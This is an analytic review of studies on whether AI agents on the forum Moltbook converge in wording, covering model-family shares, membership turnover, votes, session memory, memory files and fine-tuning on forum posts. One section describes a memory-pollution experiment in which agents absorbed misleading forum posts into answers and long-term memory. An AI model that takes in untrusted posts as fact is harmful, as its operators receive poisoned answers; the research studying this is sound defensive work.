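A family's usage can prevail through the strength of its models, w, or through its share of the talk, x, and the threshold separates the two cases. Suppose agents on the smallest Gemma model write 70 of every 100 posts and say "restart", while agents on the largest write the other 30 and say "molt". Because 70% is above the 58% threshold, "restart" spreads even though its model is weaker. If each side wrote 50 posts, the smallest model's share would fall below the threshold, and "molt" would spread because its model is stronger.

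Minegishi and colleagues kept volume equal by giving every model the same number of agents and picking speakers at random. On a forum, a few prolific agents may write much of the text, so volume could easily outweigh a moderate difference in strength. Influence also depends more on what agents read than on what others write. A post near the top of the feed may reach thousands of agents, while an unopened post has no influence on wording.

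A model's influence in a game of single labels may also differ from its influence in conversation. Haiku 4.5's label won least often in the Claude group, yet in Ko and Geiping's debates, Claude Haiku influenced most of its partners more than they influenced it. The results are compatible because Haiku faced larger Claude models in the game and mostly small models from other developers in the debates. But the debates show that a small model can lead others when it has a distinctive way of writing, such as Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation.

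### What is known about Moltbook's mix

Estimating which model family has the most volume on Moltbook requires knowing how many posts each family's agents write. The closest available figure is a count of agents in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* by Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026). They searched for model names in 22,250 posts by 10,465 agents, drawn from 17 submolts for introductions and welcomes.

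| Name found in the agent's posts | Agents |
|---|---|
| Claude | 1,014 |
| Gemini or Gemma | 82 |
| MiniMax | 63 |
| Llama | 62 |
| GPT | 35 |
| Grok | 20 |
| Qwen | 12 |
| Mistral | 2 |
| OpenClaw only, model unknown | 2,359 |
| No match | 6,696 |

Claude accounts for nearly four fifths of the agents that named a model family, but only about an eighth of the sample named one. The rest either named no model or mentioned only OpenClaw, which can run different models. The total across the rows is also 120 agents short of the number Lin and colleagues say they searched.

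The count covers only 6.1% of the 171,700 agents that Lin and colleagues report as registered on Moltbook, and agents that introduce themselves may differ from those that don't. Claude agents might be more likely to name their model. A keyword search can also mislabel an agent that mentions Claude for another reason. The search terms for GPT covered only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so an agent that called itself GPT-5 would probably have been missed. The GPT figure of 35 is therefore likely too low, perhaps by a lot.

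The counts also don't measure how much each agent wrote. A thousand Claude agents that introduced themselves and left would have less influence on the forum's wording than a dozen Qwen agents that posted every hour. The sample is good evidence that several families were present and that many agents described themselves as Claude, but it doesn't show which family wrote most of the text.

### No lasting influencers

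If a few agents stayed at the centre of Moltbook for months, the forum might come to share their vocabulary, much as a small committed minority at the hubs could tip a simulated network. Li and colleagues, whose study defined AI socialization, looked for such agents during the forum's first weeks. They built a network for each day in which every comment linked its writer to the agent it answered. They scored the agents with PageRank, which ranks an agent highly if it attracts comments from agents that attract many comments themselves.

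The top agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low. Only a handful of agents stood out on any given day, and they were not the same agents from day to day. Li and colleagues also asked on Moltbook which users were influential. The agents that replied did not agree on any names and invented some of their references.

This evidence is observational and comes from the period when newcomers were arriving fastest, so a more stable group could have formed later. Also, PageRank measures attention rather than influence on wording. An agent can attract hundreds of comments without anyone adopting its phrases, and a phrase from a little-noticed post can still spread.

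A model family could also have lasting influence even if no single agent does. If a different Claude agent were at the centre every day, no individual would dominate, but the others would still read Claude's way of writing all the time. Li and colleagues could not test this because they did not know which model each agent ran on.

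## How a forum can grow more alike though no agent changes

Suppose a forum has agents from two model families, and no agent ever changes how it writes. The similarity between two posts averages 0.6 if they come from the same family and 0.3 if they come from different ones. If one family writes a share p of the posts, the average similarity between two posts picked at random is:

S = 0.6 × [p² + (1 − p)²] + 0.3 × 2p(1 − p)

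The bracketed term is the chance that both posts come from the same family, and 2p(1 − p) is the chance that they don't. When each family writes half of the posts, S = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45. If one family's share rises to 90%, S rises to 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.18, or about 0.55, so the forum becomes more uniform even though every agent writes as before.

This is a composition effect. Someone who tracked only the average could easily mistake the rise for influence between the families. Researchers have found signs of composition effects on Moltbook, but only in observational data and without knowing which family wrote most of the posts.

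### A forum whose members keep changing

The clearest case lasted one day, 9 February. *MoltNet* counted 356,389 posts from that day containing a short command to trade or create units of a crypto token called mbc-20, or 96% of the day's posts. Two posts picked at random from that day would both be token posts about 92% of the time (0.96 squared), and token posts are nearly identical, so the forum's average similarity between posts must have jumped and then fallen back. Some agents may have started posting the command after reading about it, but the average can't distinguish them from accounts that someone had set up to post it.

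Turnover among ordinary agents is also high. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times during a 40-day crawl were inactive in its last two days. That overstates how many had left, since an agent that posts twice a week can be silent for two days. Still, most agents don't stay long. In the data behind *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li and colleagues found that agents with at least three posts lasted about three and a half weeks on average between their first and last posts. Comparing Moltbook in February and May therefore largely means comparing different agents.

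### The same agents in several communities

A small group of agents can also make separate communities look alike. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compares five Moltbook communities with the Reddit communities of the same names: consciousness, philosophy, offmychest, technology and trading. The data are posts and comments from 27 January to 9 February.

The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally authors contributed. It is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 if one author writes everything. To measure vocabulary overlap, they listed each community's 200 most distinctive words. For each pair of communities, they then divided the number of words the two lists shared by the number of different words across both. They also trained a classifier to guess which of the five communities a text came from.

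| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5,042 | 81,083 |
| Posts and comments | 73,899 | 189,838 |
| Most by a single author | 4,219 | 216 |
| Share written by the top 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Authors active in more than one community | 33.8% | 0.5% |
| Vocabulary overlap, all authors | 0.340 | 0.221 |
| Vocabulary overlap, single-community authors only | 0.194 | 0.253 |
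| Classifier accuracy, all authors | 60.3% | 74.1% |
| Classifier accuracy, single-community authors only | 80.2% | 73.5% |

When Goyal and colleagues included all authors, two Moltbook communities shared roughly 100 of their 200 distinctive words, compared with about 72 on Reddit. When they included only authors who had written in a single community, the overlap was about 65 words on Moltbook and about 81 on Reddit. They conclude that Moltbook's communities were alike mostly because they shared authors, rather than because of anything inherent in AI-generated language.

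The agents were easy to tell apart. Given a text by one of 50 prolific authors, a classifier identified the author 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit. With only ten texts per author, the figures were 80.0% and 30.4%. An agent with a recognisable style that posts in both the philosophy and trading communities uses the same phrases in both, so the communities become more alike while the agents remain distinct.

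This is another possible explanation for the uniform vocabulary that Zerhoudi and colleagues found across submolts and attributed to the models. It may not apply to the whole forum, though, because they also found that 83.9% of the agents they could link to an owner's X account were active in only one community. The five communities that Goyal and colleagues chose probably attracted agents that were more active than the forum's average.

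There are also reasons to doubt the size of the reversal. The filter removed agents that wrote in several communities, who are not necessarily the most prolific. The two groups probably overlap a lot, but Goyal and colleagues don't report how much of the text the removed agents wrote. About 42% of the Moltbook agents wrote only once, so the filter counted them as single-community authors and kept them. They make up more than three fifths of the agents that remained.

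The Reddit figures also suggest that the overlap measure is unstable. Removing 412 of the 81,083 Reddit users raised the overlap from 0.221 to 0.253. The fall on Moltbook, from 0.340 to 0.194, is more than four times as large, and the classifier changed in the direction that shared authorship predicts, so the main finding probably holds. But having less text also makes the list of distinctive words noisier, which could lower the overlap by itself. Removing the same amount of text at random would show how much of the fall comes from this noise.

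### Communities that become more alike inside

Goyal and colleagues' data cover only two weeks. *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, by Li and colleagues, follows communities for longer. It covers 42 submolts that each had at least 50 agents, 500 posts and eight active weeks, and a minimum level of commenting. It excludes m/general, the forum's catch-all community. This left 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents. The paper reports a span of 18 weeks, but the 100 days it gives for its data would cover only about 15 calendar weeks.

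The average embedding similarity between posts rose in 23 of the 42 submolts, based on a straight line fitted through each submolt's weekly averages. Each weekly average covered all pairs of posts, using at most 1,000 posts. After correction for the number of tests, 12 of the rises and 8 of the falls were statistically significant.

| Submolt | Agents | Agents that arrived in the second half | Weekly change in similarity | Trend |
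|---|---|---|---|---|
| usdc | 1,209 | 2% | +0.0454 | Rising |
| agentinfrastructure | 97 | 18% | +0.0221 | Rising |
| existential | 193 | 23% | +0.0153 | Rising |
| philosophy | 2,954 | 56% | −0.0007 | Unclear |
| consciousness | 1,591 | 54% | −0.0020 | Unclear |
| memory | 1,352 | 72% | −0.0055 | Falling |
| emergence | 727 | 52% | −0.0063 | Falling |
| introductions | 10,847 | 34% | −0.0074 | Falling |

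Among the communities where agents discuss their own nature, posts in m/existential became much more alike, those in m/consciousness and m/philosophy hardly changed, and those in m/memory and m/emergence became less alike. Smaller communities generally converged faster than larger ones.

The vocabularies of different submolts also grew further apart. Li and colleagues measured this with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two communities use every word equally often and increases as their word frequencies differ. The average rose from 0.39 in the first week to 0.52 in the last, and 816 of the 861 pairs of submolts trended upward. Some of this rise may come from sample size. Two small samples can differ in their rarer words by chance, so the divergence would rise if the submolts had fewer posts in later weeks.

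Meanwhile, a random sample of posts from all 42 submolts became slightly more varied over time. Moltbook as a whole therefore wasn't moving towards a common way of writing, though some of its specialised communities may have been developing their own.

### Why long-staying agents matter

If agents gradually adapt to their community, those that stay longest should become more alike. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only agents that had been active in at least ten of the 18 weeks. In the 31 submolts with enough of these agents, most trends in similarity were flat or falling. None of the submolts that had converged overall showed a significant rise among its long-staying agents.

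They conclude that communities changed mainly because their membership did. They propose two processes. In selective attraction, agents join communities where the posts already resemble their own. In differential retention, agents that fit in stay longer and post more than those that don't.

A test of selective attraction compared agents' first posts in a submolt with the community's average post, using only agents that first posted there after the fourth week. The similarity was 0.47, against 0.34 for a randomly chosen different submolt. In 41 of the 42 submolts, newcomers were closer to the community they joined.

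The evidence that less typical agents leave sooner is weaker. Li and colleagues divided agents by whether their posts were closer to the community's average or further from it. The closer group stayed for 3.69 weeks on average and the other group for 3.40, a difference of about two days. The closer group also wrote 8.1 posts a week, compared with 6.8.

Even these differences may partly reflect how the researchers measured fit. They compared each post with the average of the community's other posts, including those by the same agent. An agent that writes a large part of a small submolt is therefore compared partly with itself, and would seem to fit in well even if nobody else wrote like it.

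### What the arrival test can't separate

A newcomer's first post may match the community only because of its topic. Suppose an agent writes about share prices in m/trading and about context windows in m/memory. Each post will resemble its own community more than the other because it keeps to the subject, even if neither community shares the agent's style.

Li and colleagues addressed part of this problem by grouping each submolt's posts into five topics and looking for convergence within each topic. Similarity rose in 103 of 170 cases, and 27 of the trends were statistically significant. A change of topic therefore doesn't fully explain why some communities became more alike, but the pattern is much weaker than in the full data. The check covers only trends over time, so it doesn't show whether topic explains the match between newcomers and their communities.

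They also found that agents' public profile descriptions accounted for only 5.6% of the variation in the match. Agents with generic descriptions, such as "An autonomous agent powered by AI", matched their communities too. But profile descriptions reveal little about what agents post, so controlling for them controls for very little. *MoltNet* compared posts with their authors' descriptions and with randomly assigned ones. Only 5.83% of posts were closer to their author's description than 95% of the random pairings were, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. Researchers also can't see the persona file, which might specify both a topic and a writing style.

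A more serious problem is that when an agent first posts in a community, its input may already include recent posts from that community. A language model can pick up wording from its input immediately, so a first post may match the community because the agent has just adapted to it. Li and colleagues interpret the match as evidence that agents were compatible before they arrived, but showing this would require something the agents wrote before they had read the community's posts.

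The same problem affects the test of long-staying agents. An agent that adapts fully in its first post and adapts again each time it returns will show no upward trend. The test is good evidence against slow, cumulative adaptation, but not against quick adaptation that restarts with every visit.

Most agents left within weeks, so the long-staying agents are also an unusual group. Those active for ten weeks may include many with fixed templates or detailed persona files, which would make them less likely to change. Agents that adapted and then left are missing from the test. Li, Li and Zhou report strong individual inertia, which makes gradual adaptation less likely but doesn't correct for this selection.

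### Newcomers may not explain the rise

The figures on arrivals fit selective attraction poorly. If well-matched newcomers made communities more uniform, submolts with more newcomers should have converged more. Li and colleagues found that submolts where a higher share of agents arrived in the second half tended to converge less. That share accounted for 36% of the variation in the trends.

In m/usdc, where similarity rose fastest, only 2% of the agents arrived in the second half, so newcomers can hardly explain why similarity kept rising then. More likely, most of the early agents left and a few with repetitive posts remained. This would raise measured similarity even if no agent changed, because the measure compares posts rather than agents, and two nearly identical posts by the same agent count as a similar pair. A week needed only ten posts to be included, so a few agents could have written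 them all.

Li and colleagues suggest instead that a stable core of members helps a community settle on a style. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that long-staying agents didn't become more alike. Departures and changes in how much each agent posts are consistent with both that finding and the forum as a whole growing more alike. To test this explanation, a researcher could count each agent once per week and compare only posts by different agents.

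A small group of agents writes most of the text. About one in eight agents in the 42 submolts had at least five posts. These agents wrote all 348,212 posts used in the analysis of votes, which make up 92% of the total. If a few of them stop posting, the community's average can change considerably.

### Votes as a filter for conforming posts

Votes could make a community look more uniform even if its membership stayed the same. If agents upvote posts typical of the community, a feed that ranks by score will show those posts first. Readers would then see a narrower range of writing than the agents produce.

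Li and colleagues tested the first step with the logarithm of one plus a post's score as the outcome, controlling for the community, the week, the post's length and how long its author had been active. A rise of 1 in a post's similarity to the community's average, their measure of conformity, was associated with a rise of 0.28 in the logarithm. The coefficients are in different units, so their sizes don't show which variable is most strongly correlated with score, though Li and colleagues call conformity the strongest correlate because its coefficient is the largest.

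In practice the association is small. Similarity usually varies over a range only slightly wider than 1. If one post is 0.1 closer to the community's average than another, the model predicts its score plus one to be about 2.8% higher, so a post that would otherwise score 9 would score about 9.3.

As a placebo test, Li and colleagues shuffled the scores among posts in the same submolt 100 times. The average coefficient fell to 0.0008, and only four of the shuffles gave a significant result, about as many as chance would produce. The association is therefore real, but this test can't show what causes it.

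One possible cause is the author's popularity. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma, the site's running reputation score, was the best predictor of whether a post received any response. The analysis of conformity did not control for karma. A popular agent that posts often will collect votes and pull the community's average towards its own style, so its posts will appear both successful and conforming.

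Many posts also had no upvotes to rank them by, including 53.9% of those in the crawl by Zerhoudi and colleagues. Post length was almost unrelated to the number of upvotes. Upvoting became an explicit step in the agents' recurring checklist only around 1 March. After that, the share of comments with upvotes rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with upvotes fell a little.

Studies disagree on whether votes change what an agent writes next. *MoltNet* reports that they do. It compared 9,214 agents' posts before and after each agent's most upvoted post, and found that 71% of the agents then wrote posts that were less similar to their profile descriptions. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Li, Li and Zhou found that votes had a negligible effect on later posts.

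The *MoltNet* result is weak evidence of a vote effect because agents drifted from their profiles regardless of the votes they received. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average similarity between posts and profiles fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. The study period also included the wave of token posts, which resemble almost no one's profile. Moving away from a profile doesn't necessarily mean moving towards a community, either. However, votes can still act as a filter even if authors don't respond to them.

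### Who chooses the community

Selective attraction also requires the agent to choose where it posts. On Moltbook, the operator or the forum's instructions may determine this instead. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that every posting example in the archived instruction files used m/general, which held 63.4% of all posts in their crawl. The February limits also allowed an agent only one new community in its first 24 hours, and the average number of communities new agents used on their first day fell from 1.42 to 1.04.

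*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, which shares three authors with *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, complicates this explanation. It used nine weeks of activity to predict which new submolts agents would enter in the tenth. Recommending the most popular submolts worked better than a standard method that learned each agent's preferences, and adding agents' profile descriptions did not improve the predictions.

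Sorting may still occur, because one of the best methods recommended submolts that shared members with those an agent had already used. An agent that posts in one crypto community may well post in another. But this pattern could reflect the operator's purpose for the agent or the popularity of certain communities as easily as a match in writing style.

### How a family could set a community's tone

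Sorting by model family could produce the pattern found in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* without any agent changing. Suppose the two families from the opening example write equal numbers of posts in each of two equally busy communities. The average similarity is 0.45 both within a community and between the two. Then the families separate, so that one writes 90% of the posts in the first community and the other writes 90% in the second.

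Similarity within each community rises to about 0.55. Two posts from different communities now come from the same family only 18% of the time, so similarity between the communities falls to 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.82, or about 0.35. The average across the whole forum is still 0.45, because each family writes as much as before.

A model family could set a community's tone without changing any other agent. If Claude agents gathered in m/existential and agents from other families left, the community would increasingly sound like Claude. A GPT agent that joined later would read mostly Claude's phrases in the feed and might pick some up while replying. Sorting can therefore lead to real influence, and the average similarity between agents would reflect both.

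An operator can also switch an agent to a different model while keeping its name and history. If the switch is from GPT to Claude, the agent would seem to an outside observer to have adopted Claude's style, when Claude had started writing its posts. Even tracking individual accounts doesn't rule out a composition effect unless the model behind each post is known.

It is not known whether model families gather in this way on Moltbook, because none of the tests of sorting, retention or votes used family labels. Public profiles can supply few of these labels, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% mention a model, and 89% of those mention Claude. The introduction posts that Lin and colleagues searched identify more agents, so a researcher could use them to trace where self-described Claude agents later posted. But there are so few self-described Gemini and GPT agents for comparison,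 spread over thousands of submolts, that this test could detect only very strong sorting.

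## How long the effect of contact lasts in an agent

A GPT agent that joins a community full of Claude agents may use their phrases in its replies. It will still use them a week later only if something keeps them available to the model. The context window holds what the agent has read until the session ends or the window fills up. The agent can also write a phrase into a memory file and reread it later. Over a longer period, a developer can train a new model on forum posts, which affects its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

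### The current session

Studies differ on how soon a post leaves the context window. Dube and colleagues inspected a version of OpenClaw from early February 2026 and report that the agent discards its session after every visit to Moltbook. But *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), which ran thirteen agents on the forum, reports that OpenClaw kept one session open per agent across its scheduled visits. The context window held up to 200,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude models, 130,000 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 128,000 for GPT-5.4. When it filled up, OpenClaw replaced the older content with a summary.

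A borrowed phrase could last for many visits, and longer in a Claude agent than in a GPT agent that reads at the same rate. The summary might then record that the agent had discussed memory resets but omit the word "molt".

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, also found that forum content still affects agents after they leave the forum. By default, OpenClaw ran background tasks such as checking Moltbook in the same session as the operator's conversation with the agent. That session usually lasted until a reset, such as a daily one. In a controlled experiment on a private copy of Moltbook, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 read misleading posts and then did a task on the same subject. Up to 61% of their answers followed the posts. The experiment tested claims rather than wording, but the agents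 could hardly have repeated the claims unless OpenClaw had kept what they read.

Differences in versions and settings may explain the disagreement. Operators can configure when sessions reset, and a fix to OpenClaw proposed in mid-February would have removed uneventful background checks from the session record.

On Moltbook, agents bring up in one community what they have read in another. *MoltNet* found 60 submolts that discussed the mbc-20 token posts but had received none, and agents in 30 of them complained about the posts. This doesn't require a memory file, because an agent can read about the tokens in the main feed and write about them elsewhere during the same session.

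### Memory files

OpenClaw gives agents a persistent memory, but what they read on Moltbook doesn't enter it automatically. Two papers that seem to contradict each other about memory on Moltbook are therefore each partly right. Lin and colleagues write that Moltbook's agents have no persistent memory of earlier interactions on the platform, while Li, Li and Zhou list agent-level memory as a feature that Moltbook has and earlier agent societies, such as Chirper.ai, lack.

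OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the software's documentation as of November 2026, describes this memory as plain text files on the operator's machine, with "no hidden state". MEMORY.md holds long-term facts and decisions, and the agent receives it at the start of each session. Dated daily notes hold more detailed observations. A session opened with a reset command loads the current and previous day's notes, but the agent has to search for older ones. A phrase in a daily note may therefore stay in the model's context for about two days, and a phrase in MEMORY.md for as long as it remains in the file.

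Memory was less dependable when Moltbook opened. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw loaded MEMORY.md only in private sessions. It never inserted the daily notes, but reading them was part of the agent's default instructions. In the paper's experiments, continuity between sessions was "fairly unreliable".

Dube and colleagues found that feed content reaches the memory files only when the agent explicitly writes it there. They call this "goldfish-horizon cognition", meaning that the agent encounters the forum each time as if it were new. This describes the default fairly, but they go too far when they conclude that the design rules out learning from other agents, because an agent that can write to a file can save what it reads.

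Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents saved claims from forum posts to long-term memory. The agents read the posts and worked on unrelated tasks, and the researchers then asked some of them to save what they had learned. No agent saved the claims without a request. The claims reached long-term memory in 27% of runs after a casual suggestion to note anything interesting, and in 91% after an explicit request to review the session and update MEMORY.md. With the explicit request, the claims also influenced 76% of answers in a new session where the agent couldn't search the web.

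Contact can therefore have a lasting effect, but the effect depends heavily on what the operator asks for. These rates may not apply to vocabulary, because the posts made claims about software, investments and academic references, which an assistant has more reason to save than a turn of phrase. Every comment under the posts also agreed with them, a condition the researchers chose because it had influenced agents most. They didn't measure whether the notes kept the posts' wording.

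An agent can also save material when nobody asks. Before OpenClaw summarises a full session, it runs a hidden step that reminds the agent to write down anything important. By November, OpenClaw also had a background process, on by default, that moves useful material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md and excludes anything from untrusted sources. Forum posts would presumably count as untrusted, but an agent's own note that "my last molt went badly" might still get through, even though "molt" is a borrowed word.

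The persona file could preserve a phrase even more effectively. OpenClaw agents can edit their own files, including SOUL.md, unless the operator prevents it. *Behavioral Determinants* prevented its agents from doing so because of an earlier report of personality drift. If an agent added "every reset is a molt" to its SOUL.md, the model would receive that sentence near the start of its input in every session.

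Because these files are plain text, they also remain readable after a change of model. If an operator switches an agent from GPT to Claude, Claude will read notes that GPT wrote. OpenClaw can also import notes from OpenAI's coding assistant Codex and from Anthropic's Claude Code, and an agent can search them whichever model it runs on. A Claude agent could therefore pick up GPT's wording without meeting a GPT agent on a forum.

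### Testing whether individual agents change

Li, Li and Zhou looked for lasting effects in 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents, from Moltbook's launch to 8 February. Their evidence is observational, covers less than two weeks and doesn't label agents by model family. They ran three tests using the average embedding of a set of posts.

Drift was calculated for each agent with at least ten posts, as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average of the earlier half of its posts and the average of the later half. A score of 0 would mean that the average hadn't moved. Most agents drifted only modestly, and those with more posts drifted less. Some of that difference is a statistical effect, because an average of 100 posts varies less by chance than an average of five.

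The agents that did drift were as likely to move away from the forum's overall average as towards it. This is evidence against Moltbook's agents all drifting towards one way of writing, but an agent adapting to a specialised community could easily have moved away from that average.

To test the effect of votes, Li and colleagues compared each block of ten posts by an agent with its next ten. They averaged the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring posts in the first block, and checked whether the agent then moved towards the former and away from the latter:

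Net progress = (change in distance from low-scoring posts) − (change in distance from high-scoring posts)

Suppose an agent's average starts at a distance of 0.30 from both the high-scoring and the low-scoring posts. In the next block, it is 0.25 from the high-scoring posts and 0.38 from the low-scoring ones. The net progress is 0.08 − (−0.05) = 0.13, which suggests that the agent is writing more of what earned votes.

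As a control, Li and colleagues shuffled the scores within each block and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results both centred on zero and overlapped almost completely. Comparing short word sequences instead of embeddings gave the same result. *MoltNet* found, to the contrary, that agents depart from their profiles after a popular post, but it had no shuffled control, so Li and colleagues' test deserves more weight. Their test is still a weak guide to what agents would do with clear feedback. Many Moltbook posts receive no upvotes, and when most of the ten scores are equal, the choice of best and worst posts is nearly arbitrary.

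Li and colleagues' test of conversation partners bears most directly on convergence. Each time an agent commented on a post, they measured how similar that post was to the agent's previous 20 posts and to its next 20. To account for changes of subject across the whole forum, they did the same with random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. The average change in similarity was about zero, and the results for posts with the agent's comments largely overlapped those for random ones, a pattern Li and colleagues call "interaction without influence".

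The study reports its results as distributions and gives no average effect with a margin of error, so it is hard to tell how small an influence it could have detected. A brief effect would almost disappear when averaged over many posts. If answering a post raised the similarity of the agent's next post by 0.2 and didn't affect the 19 after it, the average over those 20 posts would rise by only 0.01. Agents may also comment on posts that resemble what they have just been writing about. When they move on to other subjects, similarity falls, which could cancel out a real influence. The comparison with random posts doesn't correct for this.

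A full comparison also requires 40 posts by the same agent, but the average author in the data wrote about 7.5. The result therefore comes from unusually active accounts, some of which may have run on fixed templates.

The test makes it unlikely that agents undergo a large, lasting shift towards every post they answer. It can't rule out that agents pick up single words, or that some families adapt more than others. Li and colleagues attribute the agents' inertia to the underlying model or its initial prompt. The memory software is another possible cause, since the data come from the weeks when OpenClaw's memory was least reliable. Dube and colleagues suggest having agents automatically store what they read in the feed, to see whether lasting changes follow.

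### Phrases that keep appearing and vanishing

If agents were settling on a common vocabulary, fewer new phrases should appear over time and fewer old ones should disappear. Li and colleagues tracked every sequence of one to five words that occurred at least twice in their data. They counted a phrase as active from the first day it appeared through the last. The birth rate is the share of a day's active phrases that are new, and the death rate is the share of the previous day's active phrases that never appear again. For example, if 1,000 phrases are active on Tuesday and 200 are new, Tuesday's birth rate is 20%. If 150 of the 1,000 never appear after Tuesday, Wednesday's death rate is 15%.

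The birth rate was very high at launch, then fell and levelled off well above zero. The death rate rose and then fluctuated within a stable range. Li and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary kept turning over instead of settling.

This is weak evidence about common words such as "molt". Most distinct phrases in any large body of text are rare, and the analysis gave a five-word phrase that occurred twice the same weight as a word that occurred 100,000 times. In such a short period, many phrases also seem to disappear only because the data end before anyone uses them again. Agents on a forum could agree on a few hundred common terms while their rare phrases were replaced just as quickly.

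A word can also persist on the forum without persisting in any agent. Dube and colleagues compare the stream of posts to an external memory. One agent writes "molt", another reads it and uses it in a reply, and a third reads the reply. The word stays in circulation even if all three agents forget it when their sessions end.

### How "crustafarian" spread

Lin and colleagues report that more than 521 agents, in over 80 communities, adopted the word "Crustafarian", a name for followers of a religion that agents founded on Moltbook. That is wide reach for an invented word, but only about 0.3% of the 171,700 agents they count on the forum.

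They then examined whether words on Moltbook kept stable meanings, using eight weeks of posts from 20 submolts. For each week, they gave every word a vector based on the words that appeared around it, and they measured drift as the average cosine distance between a word's vectors in consecutive weeks. Words drifted about twice as fast on Moltbook (0.226) as on Reddit (0.120). Drift was 0.111 on PTT, a Taiwanese forum whose 19 years of posts they compared month by month. For example, the words closest to "crustafarian" on Moltbook were "crustafarianism", "lorb" and "tenets" in the early weeks, and "moltatholic", "scripture" and "taoism" later.

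"Molt" was sixth on the list of words that drifted most, but the top 20 also included "br", "id" and "ref", which are probably fragments of code or formatting, so some of the drift has little to do with meaning. Much of the gap between Moltbook and PTT comes from Moltbook's text being more varied at any given time. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the time periods, drift still measured 0.101 on Moltbook and 0.017 on PTT. Subtracting these values leaves about 0.125 and 0.095, a much smaller difference. Turnover among the posters could explain part of the remainder.

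### Whether the changes in meaning have an order

Lin and colleagues also asked whether one week's drift helps predict the next week's. Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each value in a series and the value that follows it. If a word's meaning changes by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1, the autocorrelation is strongly positive because large changes follow large ones. If the changes alternate between 0.3 and 0.1, it is −1. In a long series of changes in random order, it is close to zero on average. The measure uses only the size of each change, so it doesn't show whether a word keeps moving towards the same meaning.

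| Community | Period | Autocorrelation | Distinguishable from random order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTT | 171 months | 0.622 | Yes |
| Reddit, eight subreddits | 8 weeks | 0.313 | Yes |
| r/vibecoding | First 15 weeks | 0.220 | Yes |
| Moltbook | First 8 weeks | 0.167 | No |
| r/vibecoding | First 8 weeks | 0.082 | Yes |

Lin and colleagues interpret the low value on Moltbook as a sign that its agents don't build on earlier usage. People who use a word repeatedly develop a shared sense of it, which limits how it can change, whereas models with fixed weights generate each post afresh.

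Lin and colleagues acknowledge that eight weeks is a short period and was Moltbook's entire history at the time, whereas most of the eight subreddits were well established. They added r/vibecoding, a subreddit about programming with AI that opened in February 2025, to compare Moltbook with a young human community. r/vibecoding's autocorrelation over its first eight weeks was half of Moltbook's. They emphasise that only the subreddit's value was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the human community had more order.

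Eight weeks also yield only seven weekly changes per word, too few for a reliable correlation. When Lin and colleagues cut the longer human series to the same length, the average correlation fell to 0.039 on PTT and 0.021 on Reddit, both below Moltbook's 0.167. They cite the difference between the shortened Reddit series and Moltbook as support for their conclusion, although it is in the opposite direction. The evidence that Moltbook's language has an unusually short memory is therefore weak.

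The paper's explanation doesn't quite fit Moltbook either, because it covers only agents without persistent external memory, and OpenClaw agents can keep notes. The paper leaves open whether forums whose agents do use such memory would develop more stable meanings.

The study's findings are compatible with the inertia that Li, Li and Zhou found, even though individual agents' language varied nearly six times as much over time on Moltbook as individual users' language did on PTT. An agent can write about trading one week and consciousness the next, and still return to the same average in the long run.

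Lin and colleagues had family labels for a few of these agents. Average drift was 0.032 for 82 Claude agents, 0.055 for nine Gemini agents and 0.022 for seven Llama agents. The Gemini and Llama groups are too small to show that one family drifts less than another. Drift alone also doesn't show whether an agent moved towards another family.

### Training on forum posts

Training could make the effect of contact last much longer. A model trained on Moltbook posts can reproduce their wording without a post in its context or a note in its files. Every agent running on that model would have the same tendency, including agents that have never visited the forum.

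In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) tested what such training does to a model. They fine-tuned (further trained) the finished model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. They trained it at three strengths, ranging from one pass through the posts to three, with larger adjustments to the model at each step up. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same number of Reddit posts.

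They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions. The original model scored 0.366.

| Training text | Light training | Medium training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 0.231 | 0.212 | 0.187 |
| Reddit | 0.209 | 0.213 | 0.214 |

Heavy training on Moltbook posts roughly halved the score, but training on Reddit posts lowered it almost as much, and light training on Reddit lowered it more than light training on Moltbook did. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from training on social media posts in general, rather than from anything specific to AI agents.

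Another model, DeepSeek-3.2, also rated how well the trained models' answers reflected human values and safety, on a scale of 1 to 100. The original model scored 93. After light, medium and heavy training, the scores were 91, 80 and 93 for Moltbook and 93, 75 and 87 for Reddit. The scores after medium training were very uncertain, and scores did not fall steadily with more training on either source.

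The experiment shows that forum posts can change how a model behaves even when its context contains no forum text. Brach and colleagues didn't measure vocabulary or opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen picked up Claude's. A direct test would be to ask the model about memory resets and AI rights before and after training, count how often it uses words such as "molt", and record the positions it takes.

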